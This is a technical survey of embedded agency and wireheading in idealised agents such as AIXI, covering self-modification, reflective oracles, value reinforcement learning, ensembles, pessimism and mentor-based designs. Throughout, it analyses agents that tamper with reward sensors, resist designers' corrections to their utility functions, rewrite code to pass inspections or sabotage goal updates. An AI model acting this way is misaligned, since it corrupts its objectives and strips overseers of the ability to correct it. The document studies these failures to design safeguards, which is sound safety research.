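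A robot can know its own code without knowing what the code will do. If the robot simulates its next decision, and that decision involves the same simulation, each simulation has to contain another, without end. If a program looks up a prediction of its own action and then does the opposite, no definite prediction can be right.

### Planning from outside the world

An agent is embedded if it is part of the environment it acts on. AIXI is not embedded. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) repeat a common comparison of AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is running their mind.

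When AIXI plans, it assumes that it will still be choosing the best action at every future step. Suppose pressing a button replaces AIXI's program with one that always moves left. None of AIXI's candidate environments has a variable for the rule that picks the actions, so AIXI rates the button by what it could achieve afterwards if it kept choosing well, and the replacement appears harmless. The closest it can come to representing the damage is a world that stops responding to its actions, and it would have no experience of such a world until after its program had been replaced.

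AIXI also has no true model of a world that contains another AIXI. It considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that rise towards the correct value. AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than these probabilities. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that an environment containing a second AIXI can therefore fall outside the set that the first one considers.

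The most direct fix is to have the agent predict its actions along with its observations, as if one program produced both. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI and prove that its predictor can fail even in a trivial environment where each observation repeats the last action, as the sensor in the coin game does while the switch is on. For some sequences of actions, the probability the predictor assigns to the correct observation keeps dropping below a fixed level, however much it has seen. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 solves the problem for deterministic environments, but nobody knows whether it does for those that involve chance. No program can generate these sequences, and joint AIXI may never produce one, so the agent might do well in practice.

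### Proposition 4

In his 2012 paper, Hibbard gives the agent the power to replace its own program and works out whether it would use it. At each step, a policy π takes the history h and returns an action a′ and the policy π′ that will choose the next action. Its value is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′)

where the last term averages over the observations that may follow. Hibbard's agent, π*, picks the action and next policy that together have the highest value. Proposition 4 states that π* will always pick itself as the next policy, so it will never change its utility function.

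The proof is by contradiction. Suppose π* switched to another policy because that policy had a strictly higher value. The new policy would have to do better than π* after at least one possible observation. But π* would pick the best action and next policy after that observation, so no policy can do better there.

One of the proof's three assumptions is that the discount factor stays constant. Suppose an agent gives full weight to today and half weight to every later day. Tomorrow it can have a utility of 0.6 immediately or wait another day for 0.9. Today it prefers waiting, because it values the 0.9 at 0.45 and the 0.6 at 0.3. Tomorrow it will prefer the immediate 0.6, because it will still value the 0.9 at 0.45. It would therefore gain by rewriting tomorrow's program today. Designers can avoid this by choosing a constant discount factor, so a physical agent can satisfy the assumption.

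Hibbard also assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, which is false for a physical agent. A power surge or a technician could change the program. Even read access can give the agent a reason to change itself. If inspectors scrap every robot whose program fails a check, a robot that values clean floors should rewrite its program to pass, because it can't clean floors after being scrapped.

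The last assumption is that the agent changes its policy only when the new one is strictly better. Hibbard finds this reasonable because an agent otherwise has no reason to make the effort of changing. But a physical agent can change its policy without meaning to. For example, a robot that takes a short cut past a strong magnet may have its policy altered by the magnet.

Proposition 4 applies to any utility function, so it protects whatever goal the agent started with, good or bad. A reward maximizer that keeps its goal has no less reason to tamper with its reward wire.

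### Three ways to judge a change of goals

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) study the same kind of agent without the assumption about strict improvement. They imagine a program that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it type a certain command, instead of a move, to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

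Whether the agent types the command depends on how it scores the future. The table applies their three kinds of agent to the coin game, where honest betting averages 0.875. An agent with a utility of 1 for everything is assumed to bet at random and win half the time.

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Whose later choices it expects | Value of leaving its utility function alone | Value of typing the command |
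|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Makes no difference here | 0.875 | 1 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present self's | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Realistic | Its present one | The changed agent's | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. The ignorant agent does not realize that the command will affect its later bets, so it is indifferent to typing it and may do so by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse.

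Everitt and colleagues prove that every change an optimal realistic agent makes to itself is harmless by its current standards, however it breaks ties. This is stronger than Proposition 4, which shows only that some optimal policy does not modify itself. They also point out that Hibbard's proposition holds for ignorant agents. An ignorant agent rates every change to its own program as equal to no change, and under Hibbard's rule it breaks ties by not changing. The proposition therefore does not show that an agent understands what a change would do.

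The realistic agent needs to know a lot about itself. In the 2016 model, each action combines an action in the world with a choice of the next policy, so the agent always knows which of its actions will change its program and what the new program will do. Everitt and colleagues say the next step is to let agents learn this. They also assume that changes to the agent do not affect what it observes, and that its beliefs and its record of the past stay intact. A physical robot could damage both its beliefs and its record.

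The theorem does not cover sensor tampering. A realistic chess player will not rewrite its utility function, but Everitt and colleagues note that it might still alter the chessboard program to make it report wins. To prevent this, the utility function must depend on the real game, as in Hibbard's remedy.

A realistic agent also resists some changes that its designers would want. If they gave it the wrong utility function, it will try to stop them from correcting that function. If they programmed it to explore at random, it may remove the exploration because exploring lowers its expected utility. That could make it harder for the agent to correct its model, since it would no longer learn what the switch does by trying it.

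### Learning from its own record

A realistic agent has to predict what a changed version of itself would do, which is difficult if the change makes it more capable. The agent cannot work out all the choices of a faster version without that version's computing power, and the world keeps changing while it tries.

Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, proposes an agent that learns the value of its choices from its record, in four steps:

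1. For each past step i, it works out how well things have gone from then until the present step t:

 value of step i = Σ_{j=i}^{t} γ^(j−i) · u(h_j) / (1 − γ^(t−i+1))

2. It adds these values to its history as if it had observed them.
3. It finds the most probable program for this longer history, which now has to predict the values as well as the observations.
4. It takes the action for which that program predicts the highest value.

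If γ is 0.9 and the utilities since step i are 1, 0 and 1, their discounted sum is 1.81. Dividing it by 1 − 0.9³ gives about 6.7. The division makes records of different lengths comparable, because a record of all 1s gives 10 whatever its length.

The agent looks only one action ahead, so it does not have to simulate its later decisions. Hibbard compares this with chess programs, whose ratings rise with the number of moves they look ahead. Someone who knows the trend can predict how well an improved program will play before building it. Similarly, the agent could learn that more memory tends to raise its values. It uses a single program to explain both the world and its own values, so it can also learn from improvements it observes in other agents.

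A computer could in principle run this agent, although it would need to approximate the calculations. To be computable, the design relies on the past being a good guide to how an action will affect the agent. The agent also chooses actions by predicting a number that it will calculate later. If its record suggests that losing certain memories raises this number, it may try to lose them. Similarly, a robot that scores plans by its future beliefs might erase the record of a photograph.

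An agent that takes its utility from people's values might still change people to make them easier to please. Hibbard's agent therefore compares how people would rate the same events before an action with how they would rate them after it. If the rating rises from 6 to 8, the agent gives the action a value of 0. A strict version of the rule forbids any rise at any later time, and looser versions forbid a rise on average or an upward trend.

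The comparison does not identify what caused the change, so an action could also get a 0 because people's tastes changed for some other reason. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the rule will prevent such actions, and he thinks designers may have to estimate the probability that it works.

### Agents that reason about their equals

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, found a way for a universal agent to consider worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself. Game theorists had faced the same difficulty in describing players who learn each other's strategies. An agent can learn another's policy if it gives that policy some probability from the start, called a grain of truth. The problem is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best policies for agents who believe they face a member of the class.

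In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose two players repeat the game, and the class contains only policies that cooperate until some fixed step or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. An agent unsure which of these policies it faces does best with a policy from the class, so the class has a grain of truth. If the class also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best policy is no longer in the class.

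Leike and colleagues avoid this problem with a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Given a program T, an input and a probability p, the oracle answers "yes" if T outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than p, and "no" if T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. Otherwise, it may answer at random.

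Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle says "yes" with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were 0.7, the program would output 1 only 30% of the time, so the oracle would have to say "no" every time, which contradicts q = 0.7. Only q = 0.5 is consistent, because the program is then equally likely to output 0 or 1, and the oracle may answer at random.

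An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions a and b, whose values V(a) and V(b) lie between 0 and 1. It sets up a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(a) − V(b) + 1) / 2

and asks whether this is more than one half. With the coin game's averages of 0.875 for leaving the switch off and 0.5 for keeping it on, the formula gives about 0.69, so the agent leaves the switch off.

Leike and colleagues consider the class of everything that programs can compute with the help of a reflective oracle. They prove that this class contains the best policies for agents whose beliefs cover the whole class. Such an agent can therefore have a true model of a world that contains other agents as capable as itself.

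No computer can calculate a reflective oracle's answers exactly. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can make guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, although nobody can tell when they have settled. The program answers the first k questions to a precision of 2^(−k) and checks its answers by running the programs in those questions for k steps each. It then moves on to k + 1, and revises its earlier answers if it cannot extend them consistently. Wyeth and Hutter note that AIXI may be even harder to compute.

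An agent that has a true model among its candidates may still act badly. Leike and colleagues describe two agents playing a game in which each shows one side of a penny. The first agent wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. The first repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the second wins only a third of the rounds. Each could do better by changing its routine, but neither tries because each started out nearly certain that it would lose all future reward if it did.

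One solution to this problem is Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a model at random, weighted by its probability, follows the best policy for that model for a while, and then picks again. Agents that do this eventually respond almost optimally to one another, but they typically do not learn the consequences of actions they have stopped taking.

These results are about observed rewards, so they do not apply directly to Hibbard's agent. Thompson sampling could lead his agent to tamper. If the agent gave the irrefutable spring-back model a probability of 3%, it would pick that model about 3% of the time, forever, and keep the switch on whenever it did.

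### Predicting oneself

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) corrects and extends the 2016 results and applies them to Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. Self-AIXI has one model of its policy and another of its environment, and it takes the action with the highest expected value assuming both models are right. In the same way, a person might decide whether to buy a piano by predicting how often they will practise, without planning every session.

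When Self-AIXI has a reflective oracle, its actual policy is among those it considers possible for itself, so its self-model can be true. Wyeth and colleagues point out that earlier work assumed this without giving an example. They also say that gaps remain in the argument that Self-AIXI learns to act as well as AIXI.

It is hard to justify assuming that several independent agents all use the same reflective oracle. Assuming an oracle is more reasonable for a single agent that uses it to model both itself and its environment. The convergence results should still hold if the real environment contains no oracle, as long as that environment is in the class the agent considers.

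Self-AIXI starts out treating its policy and its environment as independent. Wyeth and Hutter note that joint AIXI is more general because it does not make this assumption. The difference matters if a robot sees a magnet ruin another computer. If the robot's model explains the robot and the rest of the world separately, the robot has little reason to think that the magnet would ruin its own program. Hibbard's self-modelling agent could draw that conclusion because it uses one program to explain both.

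Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring put the whole agent inside the computation that produces its universe. In their most extreme version, the agent is a collection of bits on the memory tape of the machine that computes the environment. To Wyeth and Hutter, this approach seems to include every problem of embeddedness but assume too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. They prefer the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle, although that agent has unlimited computing power and they do not know how it would treat improvements to itself.

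### The paths an agent needs to know about

A robot can protect itself without predicting its own thoughts. For example, it can know that water in its circuits would make it clean badly without knowing which room it will clean next week. To avoid wireheading by mistake, it needs to know roughly how its actions can affect its sensors, its memory, and the program that evaluates outcomes and chooses actions.

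Majha, Sarkar and Zagami classify wireheading in more detail, starting with AIXI and then considering agents with more of their parts inside the environment. These parts may include the observation and reward channels, as well as the belief memory and updating program discussed earlier. Each part the agent can reach gives it another way to wirehead. It is therefore dangerous for a reward maximizer to learn about these parts, because it could exploit them. An agent that values the real floor and scores the future with its present model and utility function can use the same knowledge to avoid harm.

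In an example invented for this report, a cleaning robot gets a utility of 1 for each step the floor is clean, and its discount factor is 0.9. It can take a slow route that keeps the floor clean 80% of the time, or a fast route that keeps it clean 90% of the time but passes a magnet. The first trip past the magnet corrupts the robot's utility function, which then scores the camera image instead of the floor. The robot then covers its lens, and the floor is clean only 20% of the time.

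| Route | Value if the model omits the magnet's effect on the robot | Value if the model includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 8 |
| Fast | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 10) = 2.7 |

The robot takes the fast route if its model omits the path from the magnet to its utility function. Hibbard's rule about strict improvements does not prevent this, because the fast route looks strictly better. The robot wireheads by accident on its first trip past the magnet, but deliberately afterwards. All of this could happen even if its model of the floor and the camera were perfect.

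The robot does not need to know exactly what the magnet does, because a strong suspicion of corruption is enough. If it assigns the corruption a probability p, it expects (1 − p) × 9 + p × 2.7 from the fast route, which is less than 8 once p is above about 16%. If the fast route kept the floor clean all the time, p would have to be above about 28%, because the robot would have more to gain from the risk.

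The robot cannot safely learn this by experiment, because the experiment would change how it judges the result. It could learn from a robot that passed the magnet earlier, from a warning by its designers, or from exposing a spare memory chip to the magnet. It can use evidence from another robot or a spare chip only if its model treats its own parts as objects of the same kind.

Omitting either of the other two paths from the model can be just as harmful, because the robot could then wirehead by mistake. If the model omits the path to the sensors, the robot may cover its lens and expect the floor to become clean. If it omits the path to memory, the robot might hang a photograph in front of its camera to test its picture recognition, lose the record of having done so, and later mistake the photograph for the floor.

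A rough self-model can be enough for a robot, but it has to cover every way the robot's actions might affect its memory. Water, heat and people can all affect that memory, and the robot's designers may not think of everything. A broad rule, such as "anything that can damage a computer can damage me", may protect the robot better than a detailed simulation of one circuit.

### Desires about reward and about desires

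A more complete self-model also gives an agent more things to want. Steven Byrnes discusses this in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, a blog post about agents that learn a model of the world and learn from rewards which parts of it to value. He distinguishes the agent's desires from the procedure that updates them. When a reward is larger or smaller than the agent expected, the procedure adjusts the agent's desire for whatever it was thinking about at the time.

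The agent's desires can refer only to things its model represents. Once the model includes the reward signal, the agent may start to want reward for its own sake. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive, where the agent prefers more reward, all else being equal, from a strong one, where it wants only reward. He thinks the weak drive is more likely because the agent also credits other things in its model, such as food and friendship, for rewards.

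An agent may also learn about the reward signal too late to start wanting it. Suppose a child expects no reward from candy and gets a reward of 10. The difference between the actual and expected reward is 10, so the child starts to want candy. Years later, the child expects 10 from candy and learns that candy works by causing certain signals in the brain. The next candy again gives 10, so the difference is 0 and nothing makes the child want the signals themselves. Byrnes presents this as one of several considerations and says that whether an agent will want its reward signal is complicated.

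The argument is about agents that learn their goals from reward, whereas Hibbard's agent has a utility function that its designers wrote. It is still relevant to his remedy if designers train the agent to recognize what they want it to value. The more the agent knows about its own sensors and reward signal during that training, the more easily it could learn to value those instead of the floor.

An agent that knows about the procedure that updates its desires may have desires about that procedure. Byrnes doesn't mind if he comes to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind a lot if something in his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. He expects an agent would by default try to sabotage the procedure to protect its present goals, much as a realistic agent would resist a correction to its utility function. But it could also learn to want the updates to continue,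 and he hopes designers can make this happen. They might need tools to find the idea of further updates in the agent's model and make it desirable.

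## Which designs avoid wireheading even when the model is partly wrong?

An agent that learns its goals from reward may end up optimizing the reward signal itself. Designers can avoid this by writing the utility function themselves, but then it has to refer to the right part of a model that they may be unable to read. To avoid both problems, Everitt and Hutter (2016) designed an agent that learns its utility function from reward but may not take actions that would distort what it learns.

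### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter call this design value reinforcement learning. A "principal", who may be a person or a program, looks at the state of the world and sends the agent a reward equal to that state's true utility. In the chess example, the principal is a referee who sends 1 when the agent wins and −1 when it loses. The agent may have altered its sensor, so the reward it observes can differ from the one the referee sent.

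The agent does not know the true utility function. It has two sets of beliefs:

- B predicts what the agent will observe. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability that the agent then observes reward r.
- C covers what states are worth. C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function. Adding up C(u) for all the functions that give state s the value r yields C(r | s), the probability that the true reward there is r.

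When the sensor works, the observed reward is the true one, so B and C should give the same probabilities. If the agent has fixed its sensor at 1, B predicts a reward of 1 with certainty. C does not, unless every plausible utility function gives that state a 1. The agent may therefore take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. The designers do not have to list the actions that count as tampering, or find the sensor in the agent's model. They only need to be able to ask the agent for probabilities.

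After it observes a reward, the agent keeps only the utility functions that would have given this state that reward. It scores an action by the utility it expects to calculate with these updated beliefs:

V(a) = Σ_{s,r,u} B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s)

Without the constraint, this agent behaves exactly like a reward maximizer. Whatever reward it observes, the remaining utility functions all give the state that value, so its expected utility equals its expected reward. Under the constraint, the formula reduces to

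V(a) = Σ_{s,u} B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

and the observed reward drops out.

In Everitt and Hutter's worked example, the chess-playing agent can reach a neutral position or lose. It is considering two utility functions, u₁ and u₂. Both assign 0 to the neutral position, but u₁ assigns −1 to a loss and u₂ assigns 1. The true function is u₁, which the agent thinks is more likely, with C(u₁) = 2/3 and C(u₂) = 1/3.

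| What the agent does | Reward that B predicts | Reward that C implies | Does the constraint allow it? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the neutral position with a working sensor | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Loses with a working sensor | −1 (probability 2/3) or 1 (1/3) | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | Yes | −1/3 |
| Loses with the sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | No | 1 |

The unconstrained agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1. A reward of 1 after a loss rules out u₁, so the agent would then be certain that it was supposed to lose. It alters the evidence about its goal to make the goal easier to reach. The constraint forbids this action. The constrained agent expects only −1/3 from losing with a working sensor, so it chooses the neutral position.

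Everitt and Hutter write that the constraint also allows two stranger kinds of tampering, one that turns every reward into 0 and one that swaps 1 and −1. By their own definition, it allows these only in the neutral position, where neither has any effect. After a loss, the constraint forbids the swap because it would make a reward of 1 twice as likely as C implies. But if the agent thought the two utility functions equally likely, the constraint would allow the swap after a loss too. The agent would then learn the wrong function from it, though it would gain nothing by swapping.

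An agent that maximized the shorter formula directly would learn nothing about its goal if C(u) never changed. If C(u) changed after every reward, the agent's goal would shift slightly at each step, and its current goal would give it a reason to prevent further learning. Everitt and Hutter's agent has no such reason, because it scores actions with the beliefs it will have after learning. The same kind of scoring led the robot in the earlier example to put up a photograph and erase the record, so the design needs the constraint to rule out such plans.

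### The toy experiment

Everitt and Hutter tested the design on a problem with 20 states, each combining one of five situations in the world with one of four sensor settings. The sensor could work properly, reverse the sign of the reward, always show −3 or always show 3. The problem had seven reward levels, from −3 to 3, and ten possible utility functions. Each agent could move directly to any state.

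The reward maximizer always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at 3. The constrained agent chose only among the states that passed the test, and under most settings of the experiment, all of those states had a working sensor.

The constrained agent first obtained C by solving for the probabilities C(u) that reproduced B's predictions in two states where the sensor was known to work. Each state supplies at most seven equations, one for each reward level, so ten utility functions require at least two states, and two well-chosen states were enough. Designers of a real agent could do something similar by running it in situations where they are sure nobody has touched the sensor.

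The agent in this experiment had a correct model of all four sensor settings, so the result doesn't show how the design behaves when the model is wrong.

### When the agent's beliefs are wrong

The constraint compares the agent's beliefs only with each other, not with the world. Suppose a cleaning robot does not know that a certain spray fogs its lens. B and C both predict an ordinary reward, so the constraint allows the robot to use the spray. The robot has no incentive to fog its lens, because it doesn't expect the spray to do that. Everitt and Hutter accept that their agent may tamper inadvertently in this way, and that someone else may tamper with it.

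Such an accident could still do lasting harm to an agent that keeps learning, because the agent would treat the false rewards as true. In the chess example, one false reward of 1 after a loss would teach the agent to lose.

The constraint also doesn't catch the error in the rival model from the coin game, according to which the switch changes the world. A robot with a similar error believes that covering its lens removes the dirt. B predicts a clean floor and a high reward, and C also assigns a high reward to a clean floor. The constraint therefore allows the robot to cover its lens, and this time the robot has a reason to do it. Value reinforcement learning removes the incentive to falsify evidence about the goal, but it doesn't protect an agent whose model wrongly predicts that tampering will achieve the goal.

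Errors in C can make the constraint forbid outcomes with a working sensor and allow wireheading. Suppose the designers of the chess player obtain C from a lost position in which they think the sensor works, although it is stuck at 1. Only u₂ gives a loss the value 1, so they get C(u₂) = 1. If the agent then loses with a working sensor, B predicts −1 two-thirds of the time while C implies 1, so the constraint forbids this outcome. If it loses with the stuck sensor, B and C both give 1, so the constraint allows it. The agent values this second outcome at 1, so it will lose on purpose and keep the sensor stuck.

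The set C may also include utility functions that value the sensor reading itself. Everitt and Hutter point out that such a function is consistent with the observed reward whatever the agent does to its sensor, so no reward can be evidence against it. They prove that this problem disappears if every function in C ignores the state of the sensor. If C does include functions that value the reading, they suggest that these may start with too little probability to matter.

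### How closely do the beliefs have to agree?

B and C will rarely agree exactly in a real agent. If they differ slightly in every state, the constraint forbids every action, so designers would have to allow some tolerance. Everitt and Hutter ask how sensitive their results are to approximate agreement but do not answer the question, which still seems open.

A partial answer follows from their lemma that the unconstrained agent's expected utility equals its expected reward. Let η be the largest share of probability that B and C may place differently in any state. Tampering can then raise the value of an action by at most

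η · (highest reward − lowest reward)

above what C alone would give it. With the sensor fixed at 1 after a loss, B and C place 2/3 of the probability differently and the rewards span 2, so the limit is 4/3. That is exactly the difference between 1 and −1/3. In this example, tampering first becomes attractive at a tolerance of 1/3, which lets through the swap of 1 and −1 and makes a loss worth 1/3. At a tolerance of 0.05, no tampering could add more than 0.1.

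This limit covers one action and one reward, as does Everitt and Hutter's whole analysis. Over many steps, the small gains could add up. Each slightly false reward would also distort C, which the agent would use to check its next action.

### Using several models

Other designs accept that the model will contain errors and try to stop the agent from acting on them. The most drastic ignores the model when judging the agent. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* notes that a reward function with access to every past action and observation can identify exactly which fixed plan the agent has followed. It could reward only a plan that people know to be good, such as taking one step up, then steps to the right, then stopping. Under this rule, no error in the agent's model could make tampering increase its reward. But designers who already know the right plan could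 program the agent to follow it.

A less drastic method is to train several models, called an ensemble, and lower the value of any plan on which they disagree. Suppose an agent in the coin game has five models, and four of them wrongly imply that the switch changes the world. Those four give constant tampering a value of 1, and the fifth gives it 0.5. The average is 0.9, more than the 0.875 from honest play, so an agent that used the average would tamper. An agent that subtracted the standard deviation, 0.2, would value tampering at 0.7 and choose honest play instead.

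If all five models make the mistake, the standard deviation is 0 and the agent tampers. Ensembles only catch errors that vary by chance between models, as errors from a shortage of data often do. Five models that learned from the same history, in which nobody ever let go of the switch, may well all make this mistake.

It also matters what the models disagree about. The true model and its rival predict the same readings while the switch is on, so the agent has to compare the utilities that the models imply.

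MOReL, a method from 2020, uses an ensemble of models for offline learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. Where the models disagree too much about the result of an action, MOReL treats the action as leading to a bad state with no way out, so a planner stays close to what the recordings cover. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, MOReL has strong guarantees about how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one, but it comes without a definition of the exploitation it defends against.

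Designers can do the same with what the agent values. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) mentions a method by Coste and colleagues that trains several reward models and maximizes the lowest of their scores. In the example of the diamond in the vault, suppose one readout had learned to report whether the diamond is there and another had learned to report whether the camera shows it. Playing an old recording would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The lowest score would be 0, so the AI would guard the diamond instead. If every readout had learned to report what the camera shows, the AI would play the recording.

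An agent that avoids plans its models disagree about also misses some good ones. If a new cleaning method would earn 0.95 per step, and the models' estimates average 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the robot scores it at 0.85. The robot therefore keeps using its old method, which earns 0.875, and gives up 0.075 per step.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that starts with a large set of candidate models. At each step, it takes the most probable ones until together they hold more than a fixed share β of the probability. It then follows the policy with the best worst case among them:

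π = argmax_π min_ν V_ν(π)

where V_ν(π) is the value of policy π if model ν is true.

In the coin game, suppose an agent has to choose between never using the switch and always keeping it on, and considers only the true model and the rival. How easily it goes wrong depends on how it uses the two models:

| How the agent uses its models | Probability of the rival above which it tampers |
|---|---|
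| Trusts the more probable one | 0.5 |
| Averages over both | 0.75 |
| Assumes the worst, with β = 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the earlier example, where the two models started out equally probable, two coincidences in a row were enough to mislead the averaging agent. The pessimistic agent is misled only after five in a row, which happens to one agent in 32.

Pessimism also protects the agent from some dangers that it has no evidence about. Cohen and Hutter consider any event that has never happened, such as the robot painting over its lens. One candidate model is a copy of the true one, except that all rewards are 0 forever once the event happens. Until then, the two models fit the history equally well, so no experience can make the copy less probable relative to the true model. If β is high enough, the agent has to take the copy into account. Causing the event is then worth 0 in the worst case, so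 the agent does something else. If every option is worth 0, it lets a mentor, such as a person, choose.

Let w be the prior probability of the true model, and let c be the copy's probability divided by the true model's. The probability that the agent ever causes the event before the mentor does is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w)

For example, suppose w is 0.01 and the copy is 1,000 times less probable than the true model. Keeping this risk below 1% then requires a β of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true model becomes more probable before the agent takes over. The dangerous event only has to be simple enough for the agent's candidate models to detect, so the designers don't need to know what it is or be able to recognize it.

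This protection conflicts with Hibbard's training, in which the agent learns about its sensor by tampering with it. Once the agent or its mentor has covered the lens, covering it is no longer unprecedented. Covering it for a whole day would still be unprecedented, but a more specific event usually takes longer to describe. The longer description makes c smaller, so the agent needs a higher β.

The guarantee also requires the true environment to be among the candidates. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) gives conditions under which an agent eventually becomes certain of the true theory, including that the theory started with some probability. When every candidate is false, pessimism may not help. In the sticky sensor example, ten tests left the odds at about 9,800 to 1 in favour of the rival, so an agent with a β of 0.95 would consider only the rival and would tamper.

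Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that it asks for help less and less often. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 1/2, the agent learns to choose the 1 more than half the time. But they give no limit on how long this takes, and the agent requires too much computation unless its set of models is very simple. They also cite a 2003 experiment by Chris Gaskett in which agents always assumed the worst possible outcome, and their caution did more harm than good.

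### Golden handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen get a similar effect without searching for the worst model. Their agent averages over its models, but it believes that rewards can fall as low as −L, although the real ones always lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new.

Suppose the agent is earning 0.9 per step, and a new plan would raise this to 1 but has a probability p of reducing it to −L for good. The plan is worth trying if

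(1 − p) − p · L > 0.9, or p < 0.1 / (1 + L)

If the agent thought rewards could never fall below 0, it would accept a risk of up to 10%. With L = 99, it accepts at most 0.1%.

A mentor takes over for one step whenever the agent's best plan has a value of −1 or less. The mentor also takes over at random, for longer periods, so that the agent can learn from the mentor's methods. These periods slowly become rarer. With a discount factor of 0.9, the schedule in Ebtekar and Cohen's proof gives the mentor a little over half of all steps around step 1,000, about 19% around step one million and about 3% around step one billion.

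In return, they can say how fast the agent learns, which Cohen and Hutter could not. On all but about T^(2/3) of its first T steps, the agent's prospects are at least nearly as good as its best mentor's. They also prove that the agent's own planning never causes a simple event before a mentor does. An event is simple if a short program could detect it, so the proof might not cover elaborate tampering. The true environment must again be among the agent's candidates.

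Both of these agents maximize observed reward, so they have a motive to tamper with it. They refrain only because tampering is new to them, and they would lose that reason if a mentor had once fixed the reward at 1. Giving these agents Hibbard's utility function would remove the motive itself. They would then need pessimism only where their model is wrong about what tampering does.

### Shorter plans and random choices

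An agent with an imperfect model risks less if it plans less far ahead, as the safe horizon shows. This helps most when tampering takes many steps to raise the agent's utility. Suppose a robot wrongly believes that covering its lens will earn it 1 per step instead of 0.875, but the job takes five steps in which it earns nothing. The plan looks worthwhile only if γ⁵ is above 0.875, which requires an effective horizon of about 38 steps. If the robot can cover its lens instantly, shortening the horizon does not protect it.

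A short horizon also makes an agent give up useful long-term projects, such as learning about its sensor. In the coin game, the test that exposes the rival model is worthwhile only if the horizon is longer than about 16 steps.

Everitt and colleagues study quantilization, a different way to weaken an agent's search for the best-looking option, which they credit to a 2016 paper by Jessica Taylor. The agent chooses at random among the options that look good enough, rather than taking the one with the highest observed reward. Suppose there are 1,000 states, of which at most 10 have a corrupt reward and at least 100 have a true reward of 0.9 or more. The agent picks at random from the states with an observed reward of at least 0.9. At least 90 of these are truly good and at most 10 are corrupt, so its expected true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An agent that took the highest observed reward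 might end up in a corrupt state with almost no true reward.

The drawback is that the agent also settles for 0.9 when it could safely have had 1. The method works only if corrupt states are much rarer than good ones. A robot that can cover its lens wherever it stands has as many covered states as uncovered ones. If every covered state shows a perfect reward, at least half of the states that look good to the robot have a covered lens.

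### Asking a person

An agent can ask a mentor for an action or for a judgement about its plan. Cohen and Hutter prefer asking for an action, because people may fail to recognize that a long sequence of steps ends in disaster even though they would never carry it out themselves. For example, a person might not notice that a robot's cleaning plan will leave soap on its camera lens, but would clean the room without soaping the lens. Ebtekar and Cohen contrast asking for an action with a method by Saunders and colleagues, in which a person blocks dangerous actions until a program has learned to do so. That person has to recognize every dangerous action, whereas a mentor only has to know a safe one.

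The agent also has to know when to ask for help. If it asks only when its most probable models disagree, it will not ask about an error that they share. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) instead has the agent measure how far the present situation is from ones it has asked about, assuming that an action is probably safe if the mentor approved it in a similar situation. This catches mistakes in unfamiliar situations, even when the agent is confident. But a photograph of a clean floor looks very similar to a clean floor to the camera, so the comparison would also have to include the agent's record of what it has done to its camera.

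People make mistakes too. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) considers a learner that trusts an expert who sometimes gives misleading evidence. Once the share of bad evidence passes a threshold, which depends on the problem, the learner becomes "confidently wrong" and keeps losing at a steady rate. Suppose a robot assumes that a person's answers are right 90% of the time, but a misleading picture makes 60% of them wrong. After ten answers, the robot will typically assign odds of 81 to 1 in favour of the wrong conclusion.

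If the person advising the robot judges the floor through the robot's own camera, covering the lens would mislead them both in the same way. Asking the person more often would then only make the robot more certain. To correct the robot's mistake, the person needs a view of the floor that the robot cannot block, which may mean walking into the room.
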